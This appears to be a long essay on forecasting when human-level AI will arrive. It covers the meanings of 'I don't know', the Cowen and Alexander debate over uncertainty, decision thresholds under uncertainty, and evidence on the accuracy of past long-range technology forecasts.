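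Someone who treated every opinion about AI as reasonable could learn nothing from METR's task horizons or any other evidence. To learn from evidence, they must first rule out some opinions as unreasonable, which means claiming to know at least a little.

### The apple tree

Yudkowsky published "I don't know", an edited instant-message conversation about that phrase with someone called X, on December 21, 2006, about four years before he spoke to Baez. X thinks that admitting ignorance is sometimes better than giving a best guess, and asks how many apples are on a tree outside that neither has seen. Yudkowsky answers 10 to 1,000.

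He then says he would risk $1 to win $1 million if the tree has fewer than 20 apples, and that accepting this bet reveals a probability whether or not he admits to having one. Anyone who accepts it must think the chance is better than about one in a million. That is a very loose lower limit, but smaller prizes tighten it. A person who would risk the dollar to win $9, but not for anything less, puts the chance at 10%.

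Yudkowsky argues that people cannot avoid such bets. Someone who says "I don't know" about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, must still either sign up or not. Most such people don't, so they act as if they had judged it a bad bet. He suspects that they often say "I don't know" to avoid examining the guess they are acting on.

X replies that an employee who gives a boss a guess may be blamed if it is wrong. Yudkowsky agrees that saying "I don't know" can be safer, but he distinguishes staying out of trouble from helping someone else understand the world more accurately. If the employee keeps quiet, the boss will still make a plan, but without what the employee knows. Yudkowsky regards the phrase as something to say, never something to think. An AI researcher who tells a reporter that nobody knows when AGI will come may therefore have quite a definite private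 view.

The best replies came from readers who thought "I don't know" could be more useful than Yudkowsky allowed. In *SEQ RERUN: “I don’t know”*, a later forum thread on the dialogue, one commenter said the phrase can mean "I probably don't know any more about this than you do". A guess of 10 to 1,000 would then mislead the listener, who might take it as new information. Yudkowsky accepts this use in the dialogue. When asked for the name of a man outside, he says he could answer "I don't know" even though he knows which names are common, because X knows that too.

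Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky's guess did contain information, because he had assumed that the tree was an apple tree in bloom. A range based on such an assumption can be wrong. A third reader pointed out that the tree might well have no apples, and Yudkowsky's range left out zero.

People also tend to hear more confidence than the speaker intended. A commenter in the same thread warned that a listener may treat a 55% chance of "yes" as 75%. In that case, "I don't know" would leave the listener closer to the truth. Someone else suggested giving the estimate but starting with "I'm making this up, but". That seems better than "I don't know" when the listener will hear the warning, but worse when a journalist is likely to cut it from the quotation.

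The most useful reply uses the example of a box whose owner is 95% sure it weighs between 10 and 50 pounds. If a friend asks how heavy it is, the owner says "I don't know", because the range is too wide to help with most things. If the friend then mentions that a shipping company has a limit of 70 pounds, the owner can answer that the box is almost certainly light enough. But if the friend adds that the mafia will kill them if the shipment goes wrong, 95% is no longer enough, and the owner should suggest weighing the box on the bathroom scale.

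The best answer to when human-level AI will arrive depends on the decision it is meant to inform, even if the person answering knows no more in one case than in another. A researcher who says "I don't know" when asked for the year might still be able to help someone who asks whether a forty-year mortgage or a six-month course is safe from disruption.

Another commenter found a way for people to show how unsure they are while still betting. A trader might offer to buy a contract on Hillary Clinton winning the 2008 election at 23 cents and to sell it at 29. For a contract on somebody recovering from cryonic freezing by 2040, the same trader might buy only at 8 cents and sell only at 44. The gap between the prices shows how unsure the trader is, which a single probability leaves out. The pair of prices also resembles the committee, with each price near one end of the committee's range.

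A critic answered that the gap makes no sense, because a trader should buy the contract if they think it is worth more than the market price and sell if they think it is worth less. Others mentioned trading costs and risk aversion, which would explain a small gap. A gap of 36 cents is harder to explain unless the trader lacks an exact estimate or suspects that the people on the other side of the trade know more.

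### Three meanings of "we don't know"

These exchanges suggest three honest meanings of "we don't know when human-level AI will arrive".

| What the speaker means | What a listener can infer | A question that helps |
|---|---|---|
| I hold no probability distribution over dates | The speaker finds the evidence too thin; nothing about early or late | Are there any odds at which you would bet on arrival by 2036? |
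| I hold a very wide distribution | Early and late dates both have a real chance | What are your quartiles? |
| I have nothing to add to what you know | No reason to change an estimate | What do you assume I already know? |

Someone who has no probability distribution over arrival dates gives no support to any date, so a listener who concludes that human-level AI must be far off is adding that inference. A well-informed speaker who says "we don't know" can still lower the listener's trust in precise forecasts. As a commenter in the rerun thread put it, an expert on voting who admits to not knowing which voting system is better also implies that less informed people shouldn't be sure.

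Suppose 60% of specialists would say "nobody knows" if the date were unpredictable, and 20% would say so if it were predictable. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a listener who started at a 50% chance that the date is unpredictable should move to 75% on hearing that answer. The listener's odds between 2030 and 2090 should stay the same, unless specialists are more likely to give that answer if one of those dates is right than if the other is.

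A listener learns much more from a wide distribution. Yudkowsky gave Baez one when he said he had no idea but also offered a rough median and called another century very unlikely. People easily confuse this with having no distribution. In the forum thread *What To Do*, one user accused Yudkowsky of hypocrisy for not knowing when an intelligence explosion would occur, after he had written a dialogue against saying "I don't know". Another replied that the dialogue was about refusing to assign probabilities at all, while Yudkowsky had only refused to claim more precision than his knowledge allowed. The Future of Life Institute's statement that nobody can be sure of either outcome this century also fits a wide distribution.

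When a speaker who has nothing to add says "I don't know", the answer gives the listener no information, and the listener should keep the same odds as before. But the speaker has to guess what the listener knows. Two machine learning researchers who follow the same results can say "I don't know" to each other without leaving out anything useful. If one of them says it to a retired teacher who last read about AI in 2015, the teacher may keep a ten-year-old estimate that the researcher could have corrected in a minute.

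None of these rows covers a speaker who hides a definite view. The listener can't detect this from the phrase alone, though a refusal to answer any of the follow-up questions is a hint. Another commenter in the rerun thread distinguished people who use "I don't know" as a starting point, and want to find out more, from those who use it as a stop sign and take it as permission to stop thinking about the question or to believe whatever they like.

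### From "we don't know" to "not soon"

Many people hear "nobody knows when" as "not any time soon". A respectable argument for this, made by a commenter in *What To Do*, is that the less you know, the more widely you spread your probability and the less of it falls in the near future, so the safer you should feel for now.

That is true only of people who began by expecting an early date. Take someone who is sure that human-level AI will arrive in the next five years and then decides that any year in the next hundred is equally likely. The chance of arrival within ten years drops from 100% to 10%. But someone who was sure it would come between 2070 and 2090, and who makes the same change, goes from 0% to 10%. Admitting ignorance makes one of them calmer and the other more worried. (The hundred-year window is arbitrary, and a different one would give a different figure.)

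Scott Alexander's blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, names the more general mistake of reasoning from "the situation is completely uncertain" to "therefore, it'll be fine". Alexander says that people made this mistake about AI timelines for years, treating their ignorance of the date as a reason to think it was distant, and that the answer to such a question sometimes turns out to be "soon". His main target, though, was an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen about what AI will do to the world.

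### Cowen's argument and Alexander's reply

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen argues that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble, with their country dominant and no truly radical technological change, and that AI will end that period. Nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what they would lead to, and Cowen thinks nobody can predict AI's medium-term or long-term effects either. He recommends "radical agnosticism" and considers every specific scenario pretty unlikely, including the one where AI wipes out humanity.

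He also says that people who think hard about AI become so gloomy because destruction is easier to describe than a good future, which has many parts that have to fit together. The longer they argue about the subject, the more pessimistic they get. He therefore gives little weight to someone having reasoned their way to predicting doom.

None of this means "not soon". Cowen wrote that radical uncertainty would probably arrive pretty soon. His conclusion that we should "take the plunge" depends on a further claim, that nobody can keep things as they are. Since he thinks the old stability will end anyway, he asks whether we will at least get something in return for the upheaval. He expects immense benefits from more intelligence, including help with other dangers to humanity, and would rather the United States led than China. He also supports work on aligning AI with human aims, and says he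 has funded some of it.

Alexander considers three ways in which uncertainty might support Cowen's lack of alarm. One is that inventions have hardly ever threatened to kill everyone, so we should assume that AI won't unless there is a strong argument that it will. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. There is no record of past starships, and he thinks there is none for AI smarter than people either. If we count the hundred or so major inventions since farming, none has wiped out humanity, which gives a rate of about 0%. But the rate is about 100% if we count the dozen or so times a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one, because the older species died out each time. Uncertainty is no reason to choose one rate over the other.

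Another possible argument is that there are so many scenarios that each must be improbable. The aliens could be scientists, missionaries, traders or long dead, and killing everyone is only one of many options. But splitting a harmless scenario into ten detailed versions makes the list longer without making the starship any safer. The last possible argument is that a claim without proof deserves a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to how some doctors told people to relax early in the coronavirus outbreak because there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans.

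Cowen describes extinction by AI on Marginal Revolution as a distant possibility "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", so Alexander's objection to counting scenarios is fair. The same reasoning would make any broad disaster look unlikely. Alexander is less fair to the rest of the argument. He quotes the passage about unpredictability and the call to take the plunge, but leaves out the claim between them that stability is ending anyway. He also leaves out Cowen's support for alignment work. Cowen argues that going ahead is better than the alternatives, which also have unpredictable results. Without the missing passages, he seems to argue that AI is safe because it is unpredictable.

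Alexander also doesn't answer Cowen's point about gloomy reasoning. If people do drift toward pessimism as they argue, their arguments should get somewhat less weight. But Cowen doesn't show how much less, and even if they got far less, the remaining risk could be worth worrying about.

Cowen isn't consistently agnostic. He writes that the good from AI "will considerably outweigh the bad", which is the kind of long-term prediction he says nobody can make. In Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, Justin Weinberg similarly calls it a bold prediction to say that AI will upset most people's lives as unpredictably as fire or printing did. He adds that uncertainty doesn't make speculation pointless. The claim that stability will end anyway also needs support, because changes can come faster or slower even if nobody can stop them. Someone who took radical agnosticism seriously would be as unsure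 of the benefits as of the dangers, and could not use that agnosticism to choose between rushing and waiting.

### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

Alexander ends with his own rule that people who are totally uncertain about a statement, such as that "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%, and should give a specific argument if they prefer another number.

It is hard to find a better probability than 50% for a single statement made of nonsense words, because you have no more reason to believe the statement than its denial. But 50% doesn't work for dates. Someone who feels totally uncertain about whether human-level AI will first arrive in the 2030s, and equally uncertain about the 2040s and the 2050s, would give each decade 50%, for a total of 150%. It can first arrive in at most one of those decades, so the total can't exceed 100%.

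Rewording the statements as "by a certain year" doesn't help, because a 50% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2046 leave no chance of arrival in the ten years between. A forecaster who applies the rule to every year from next year to the year 3000 is making a very specific forecast while claiming to know nothing: a 50% chance that AI arrives by the end of next year and a 50% chance that it doesn't arrive before 3000.

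The rule fails for the same reason as the long list of starship scenarios. Dividing the future into "it happens by 2036" and "it doesn't" is only one way of dividing it, and nothing guarantees that the two parts are equally likely. Alexander could answer that nobody is totally uncertain about dates, since we know that arrival in the 2030s would rule out arrival in the 2040s. That saves the rule, but then it almost never applies to a question anyone would ask. He doesn't rely on it himself. In Astral Codex Ten he gives a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and he bases his quartiles for AGI on judgments about AI.

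People may still follow something like this rule without noticing, as many of the Americans in GovAI's 2018 survey perhaps did.

### Deciding before anyone knows

Yudkowsky told Baez that he would have chosen the same work whether AI was twenty years away or sixty, because he thought the fate of humanity was at stake and almost nobody was working on the problem. *Timescales Matter*, a forum post written in reply, argued that the date does matter to such a choice. It said that long-term activism was probably pointless if AGI was likely within a couple of decades, because it would take too long to have any effect, and that working on AGI now was probably pointless if it wouldn't come this century. One commenter suggested dividing the work, with one person researching AI and a trusted friend doing activism.

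Most planners are closer to the second situation. Suppose that in December 2026 the director of a state retraining program has to decide whether to prepare for the arrival of human-level AI by the end of 2036. Preparing costs $20 million. If AI arrives in time, the preparation will save $100 million in emergency spending, and if it doesn't, the $20 million is wasted. With *p* as the chance of arrival within the ten years, preparing saves money on average when

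*p* × $100 million > $20 million

so the director should prepare if *p* is above 20% and hold back if it is below. "We don't know" doesn't appear among the options.

The forecasts fall on opposite sides of the 20% threshold. LEAP's experts put the chance of AGI, as judged by a majority of their panel, at about 20% by 2039, which implies a little less by 2036. The median leader at the Summit on Existential Security put it at 50% by 2033. If preparing cost $2 million, the threshold would be 2% and both forecasts would justify preparing. If it cost $90 million, the threshold would be 90% and neither would. As with the box and the shipping limit, a better estimate is worth paying for only when it could change the decision.

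If a director thinks the evidence supports only a range, from 5% to 60%, the choice is clear when the threshold is 2% or 90%, because the whole range lies on one side of it. A threshold of 20% falls inside the range, and the theory of imprecise probabilities may then permit either choice. The choice doesn't prove what the director believes, since the governor may have ordered the spending or the legislature may have already used up the money. The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that behavior reveals what a person wants only in some situations, and that we can't tell which without knowing more about the person's state of mind.

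With these costs, preparing for human-level AI pays off on average only if the chance that it arrives by 2036 is above one in five. A director who says that nobody knows, and leaves the budget as it is, is therefore acting as if the chance is lower than that. Waiting a year for better evidence is also a bet that AI won't arrive before preparations that start late can be finished.

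## Whether technology forecasts decades ahead have been any good

The retraining director needs a ten-year forecast, and many of the dates people give for human-level AI are much further off. How much to rely on those dates depends partly on how accurate past long-range forecasts have been.

### Why accuracy falls with lead time

Small errors in a predicted growth rate compound over time. Suppose a forecaster expects computing power per dollar to rise by 40% a year, and it actually rises by 35%. After five years the forecast is about 20% too high, which may not matter much. After 25 years it is about two and a half times the actual figure.

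A new machine may also need several inventions that don't exist yet. If it needs two, and each has an independent 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that both do is 81%. If it needs ten, the chance is 35%. The forum post *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* makes a similar point about a forecasting tournament, saying its long-range answers seemed more like an opinion poll than a set of predictions. Multiplying the chances is too pessimistic when there are several ways to build the machine, since only one has to work, but someone forecasting decades ahead usually can't list the inventions needed.

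People who forecast technology decades ahead get feedback too late to learn from it. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a 45-year-old who says a technology is 25 years away will be 70 before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, drew on psychological research to list the conditions under which experts judge well. Experts do best on repetitive tasks with predictable problems and quick feedback. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive clearly meets only one condition on the list, which is that people expect some errors. Slow feedback also removes a reason to be careful, because a forecaster who has retired by the due date loses little by being wrong.

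Some studies have measured how accuracy changes as forecasts look further ahead. In the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments that psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed. Superforecasters were still clearly better than chance at that point, and roughly as accurate as they were four months ahead. Tetlock has written that in an earlier study, experts' accuracy fell toward chance five years out. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the subject for Open Philanthropy in 2019, checked that study's figures and found a smaller drop than he had assumed.

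### Muehlhauser's search for a track record

Open Philanthropy makes long-range forecasts when it decides on grants, so Muehlhauser wanted to know how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead tend to be. A new experiment would have taken at least ten years, so he looked for old forecasts. He found a few studies that had scored large collections of them, and commissioned another. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from any of these studies.

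Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would have counted. Another from 1964 was that there would be a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be right or wrong depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Other forecasts were precise, such as one from 1980 that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 (it was about 6.1 billion). But the data needed to check a precise forecast may be missing. To check a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, the scorers had to guess from figures for other years.

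Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Words like "possibly" and "likely" don't solve this, because people use them to mean very different probabilities.

Another problem is that few of the old exercises allow their forecasts to be compared with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people or a straight extension of the past trend. Without that comparison, a judge can't measure skill, because anyone can build a perfect record by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above 5 billion.

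Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the results. Forecasters seldom competed on the same questions, and some exercises used scoring rules that didn't reward honest probabilities. Muehlhauser also found that when one group of forecasters did better than another, the studies couldn't show why, and that the questions often differed from those a grantmaker has to answer.

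Muehlhauser found that almost nobody had properly tested long-range forecasting, which is as much a problem for people who call it hopeless as for people who rely on it. The AI Impacts surveys avoid two of the faults on his list, since they define the event and ask for probabilities. But their respondents lose nothing by being wrong, and there is still no agreed baseline for the date of an event that has never happened.

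### Karnofsky's more favorable reading

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was less discouraged. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he asked the firm Arb Research to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought a lot about technology but were famous for entertaining readers, so he wasn't selecting people for having been right. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and none of their fiction.

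| Writer | Right, 30 or more years ahead | Wrong | Share right | Difficult technical predictions with a definite date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 5 right, 1 wrong |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 6 right, 5 wrong |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 0 right, 1 wrong |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that people in 2014 would study documents and read books on their phone screens. He also thought ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

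Karnofsky calls the overall record mediocre but not hopeless. He argues that today's forecasts of advanced AI involve far more work than the casual remarks in that record, and that even a 50% hit rate on hard questions would be enough reason to take them seriously. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a well-known book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were accurate. Muehlhauser had called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident because he took them to be 90% to 95% sure of their forecasts. Karnofsky replies that someone can be overconfident and still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true.

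The scores are much weaker evidence about dates, since they mostly measure whether a technology arrived at all. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the average lead time from the same writer's dated predictions. Only 18 difficult technical predictions had a definite date and a clear result, and 11 of those were right. Karnofsky also admits that he has no benchmark for a good score, a gap Muehlhauser had complained about.

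Accuracy scores can depend heavily on who does the scoring. An admirer of Ray Kurzweil cited a Wikipedia list of his predictions and put his accuracy at 86%. The blogger Dan Luu checked the same list and got 7%. Luu chose which futurists to review from another Wikipedia list, and all of them had poor records. The people he found more accurate, including Microsoft's early leaders, knew their subjects deeply, but he picked them from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims, so a perfect record can come from choosing easy questions.

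Kurzweil is only one forecaster, and a bold one, but his record offers a rare comparison between 10-year and 20-year forecasts. In 1999 he made predictions for both 2009 and 2019. According to Karnofsky, assessors found about as many true as false for 2009, but almost three times as many false as true for 2019.

Luu blames Kurzweil's method. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. He said he was extending a trend, but the true annual increase was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it wasn't speeding up.

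### Tetlock's test of forecasts up to 25 years old

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people how likely certain political changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

One set of questions, asked in 1988 and 1997, was whether certain countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test explosion. Each list had 21 countries, such as Pakistan, Iran and Brazil, and left out easy cases such as Iceland. Thirteen people answered in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons, and 34 answered in 1997, including 11 specialists. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change in 40 cases, through secession, war or negotiation. Nine of them specialized in that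 subject.

By 2022, India, Pakistan and North Korea had become declared nuclear powers. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so the answer was "yes" for 5 of the 42 entries. Borders had changed in 9 of the 40 cases. The table gives average Brier scores across all three lead times, where lower is better. The last column shows roughly what someone would have scored by forecasting the actual overall rate of change for every case, which nobody could have known in advance.

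| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | True frequency for every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | About 0.13 |

Specialists were better than non-specialists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. When specialists put the chance that a country would declare it had nuclear weapons above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that their lead also grew with time. If you picked one country that went nuclear within 25 years and one that didn't, specialists would have given the first a higher probability about 97% of the time, and non-specialists about 89%. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, where errors grew with lead time two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

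This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but it is limited. The nuclear result depends on three countries. India had set off a nuclear device in 1974, and experts already knew that Pakistan and North Korea had weapons programs. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that they chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance. The follow-up article attributes the high scores to both easy questions and unusually good forecasters.

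Two of the other results bear on AI surveys. Averaging people's answers helped most at 25 years, which supports the case for pooling many researchers' dates. But people didn't raise their probabilities enough as the period grew longer. If the risk stays constant, the chance that an event happens at least once in *n* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

where *f* is the chance in one period. A 20% chance in five years therefore implies 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. Most people who began at 10% or more gave later figures below what the formula implies. The same habit might be part of the reason why AI researchers give later dates when a survey fixes the years and asks for probabilities.

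A bigger limitation of the study as evidence about human-level AI is that forecasters didn't have to predict an invention. Nuclear weapons had existed for more than forty years when Tetlock asked his first question, so forecasters only had to judge who would build them next.

The closest he came to asking about an unprecedented event was a 1997 question on whether a nuclear weapon would be used in combat, which had not happened since 1945. Specialists put the chance within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Similarly, someone who gives human-level AI a very low chance each year will have an excellent record until the year it arrives.

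### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

People who distrust predictions of a long wait often cite inventors who didn't foresee their own success. Yudkowsky made the best-known argument from these stories in 2017. He argued that experts who say a technology is fifty years away base that estimate mostly on not seeing how to build it. They still can't see how two years before the breakthrough, so they give the same estimate then. People outside the leading project know even less, in his view. He added that researchers judge difficulty by their current tools, although within five years a student can do in a week what the whole field can barely do now.

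Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. One was that a robot could not put away the dishes without breaking any. The other was that AI would not reach 80% to 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where it then scored 50% to 60%. A few months later a system reached about 70%, which didn't refute the prediction but closed much of the gap. He concluded that there won't be an unmistakable sign that AGI is near, so nobody should wait for one.

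His historical examples are weaker than they look. In the first, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later. The figure comes from Wilbur's November 1908 speech in Paris, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*. In another account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur wrote that he had expected people to fly one day, but not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered him saying "not within a thousand years". The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission repeats the last two versions but not the fifty-year figure.

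All three are recollections from after the brothers had succeeded, and the forecasts they report differ by centuries. But they agree that Wilbur was deeply discouraged. The 1901 glider had produced too little lift, and the brothers doubted that they would ever resume their experiments. The story is good evidence that a leading inventor can be badly wrong about what is two years away, but poor evidence that Wilbur had made a considered forecast.

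Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms at a scientific meeting in Leicester on September 11, 1933 (*Atomic Transmutation*, 1933). He said anyone who looked for a source of power in these experiments was talking "moonshine", though accounts of his exact words differ. In one, he correctly explained that firing protons at atoms could not be expected to yield energy on average. In another, he limited the claim to present knowledge and "the means at present at our disposal".

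Neither version includes a date. Yudkowsky says the remark was about nuclear fission, but fission was not discovered until 1938. He uses it to show how today's tools make a goal look hopeless, and it suits that purpose. In *England 1933*, Leo Szilard recalled that he was walking through London that autumn, thinking over Rutherford's statement, when he saw how a nuclear chain reaction might be possible.

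In 1939, three years before he ran the first nuclear chain reaction, Enrico Fermi reportedly doubted that one was possible. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about chain reactions, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi called them a remote possibility, which he said meant 10%. That was his estimate of whether a chain reaction was possible at all, not of when someone would produce one. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi said a year later that nuclear power was fifty years away, but he had not kept the source.

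A more general objection is that people choose these stories because the technology arrived, and rarely retell those in which an expert said "fifty years" and was right. Many other forecasts expected technology too soon. In 1960 Clarke imagined that factories might be using cheap power from fusion reactors to extract metals from seawater before the end of the century. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by 2000 computers would pass for human about 30% of the time in a conversation test. They couldn't, although chatbots have done so since. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade.

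The objection succeeds against anyone who uses the Wright brothers to argue that AGI must be near. It is weaker against Yudkowsky, who pointed out that people also said "decades" when flight really was decades away.

However, even a perfect forecaster would sometimes look foolish in this way. A reader answered Yudkowsky with the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls just before the 1 comes up, and both estimates are correct. If an invention has the same chance of arriving every year and a median wait of fifty years, its chance of arriving within two years is about 2.7%. If careful people gave that median for a hundred unrelated inventions, about three would arrive within two years, and those would become the famous stories. To show that experts do worse than this, Yudkowsky would need to count all the forecasts,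 not just the memorable ones. The example does support his warning about waiting for a sign, though, because the last roll before the 1 looks like all the others.

### The AI predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected

Armstrong and Sotala counted forecasts from a set of 257 predictions about AI, published since 1950, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had found. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor had given a range.

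The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. The most common prediction, made in 34 of the 95 cases, was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. One explanation is that such a date is near enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too far off to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested another explanation, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The date was within five years of the predictor's expected death in only 12 of the 55 cases they could check.

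Their most striking claim was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. They reported that 34% of 62 expert predictions and 39% of 33 non-expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. If that claim were right, it would suggest that AI researchers know nothing useful about the date.

In 2016, AI Impacts showed that the comparison was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace noticed that the published data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It had a column for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or a philosophical argument, and exactly 62 predictions had that label. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this column as a list of experts, and they agreed that this was a mistake. Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison, because they had given arguments for some of their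 predictions but not for others.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

| Predictors | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though some of them are very small. People who work on AGI give early dates, perhaps because people who expect it soon are more likely to choose that work. Most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so the data could show whether the groups agreed with each other, but not which forecast better.

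The correction doesn't change the overall cluster or the wide disagreement, because neither depends on who counts as an expert. The disagreement means that most of the predictors must be wrong by many years. Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions had already failed, with much the same spread of waiting times as the rest. That is a reason to doubt newer predictions of "about twenty years", but it is weaker than it seems, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012 and so only predictions that were too early could have failed by then. A prediction of 2150 could not have been among the 15, even if it turns out to be more than a century too late.

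### Which long-range forecasts show skill

People have had some success forecasting quantities that change slowly and are regularly measured, such as world population. Armstrong and Sotala call Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, a wildly successful prediction. Specialists can also tell, decades ahead, which of several known candidates are most likely to change, at least for nuclear weapons.

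There is weaker evidence that people can judge what will eventually be possible. The forum post *Futurism's Track Record* reports the impression, based on many old predictions, that futurists were far better at this than educated opinion at the time, but often expected things too soon. Asimov's phone screens and Turing's conversation test fit that pattern. Nobody has shown comparable skill at predicting, decades ahead, *when* a new kind of technology will arrive.

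Whether human-level AI belongs with the hard cases depends on what is left to do. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress through "grind", meaning a lot of money and work, from progress that needs a new insight. People predict grind fairly well, especially when they are not running the project themselves, but they are much worse at predicting insight. Their example in 2012 was the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be proved. Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved it in November 2026.

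The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, appears to grow through steady, incremental work. That is the best reason to extrapolate the trend, but the extrapolation depends on the assumption that no essential idea is missing. Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy shows the risk of expecting a trend to speed up.

The lead times also differ greatly. A forecast of 2028 made in late 2026 covers about two years, so the poor record of forecasts made decades ahead is weak evidence about its accuracy. That record is a much better reason to doubt the date of 2098 for full automation of labor, or anyone's confidence that human-level AI will take centuries.

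## How much "decades" or "centuries" tells a listener

Many people who expect a long wait for human-level AI just say "decades" or "centuries" without naming a year. That may be wise, since dates set decades ahead have a poor record. How much a listener learns from such an answer depends on what they already believed, and the forecasts of the expert panel LEAP are convenient to use as those prior beliefs.

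In a simplified version of their answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, experts gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. That makes five outcomes about equally likely: AGI arrives by 2039, between 2039 and 2050, between 2050 and 2065, between 2065 and 2100, or after 2100 if ever.

We assume for now that the speaker is always right. An answer then carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, where *p* is the probability that the listener, before hearing the answer, gave to the periods it doesn't rule out.

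| Answer | Periods left open | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| "By 2039" | 1 of 5 | 2.32 |
| "Between 2039 and 2065" | 2 of 5 | 1.32 |
| "After 2050" | 3 of 5 | 0.74 |
| "By 2100" | 4 of 5 | 0.32 |
| "Decades, centuries or never" | 5 of 5 | 0 |

In December 2026, two decades away means 2046, so "after 2050" is the closest match here to a plain "decades". That answer carries less than one bit of information, which is what the result of a fair coin toss carries. "Decades, centuries or never" carries no information if the speaker means that anything could happen, and 0.32 bits if the speaker means to exclude the years before 2039. The listener may have to ask which was meant.

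How much a listener learns from an answer depends on what they already believed. Someone who thought there was only a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2050 would get 3.3 bits of information from hearing "after 2050", while someone who was already 95% sure of it would get 0.07 bits.

Bits also don't measure how useful an answer is. "Not between 2065 and 2100" and "not by 2039" each rule out one period and carry 0.32 bits. The first doesn't help the director of the state retraining program decide whether to prepare for human-level AI arriving by the end of 2036, while the second settles the question if it is certain to be true.

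### When the speaker could be wrong

No forecaster of human-level AI is always right, so the director has to treat "decades" as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that speakers say "decades" 80% of the time when human-level AI will arrive within ten years, and 95% of the time when it is further off. The 80% is high because an expert who can't yet see how to build something may say "decades" until shortly before someone builds it, as a few famous inventors did.

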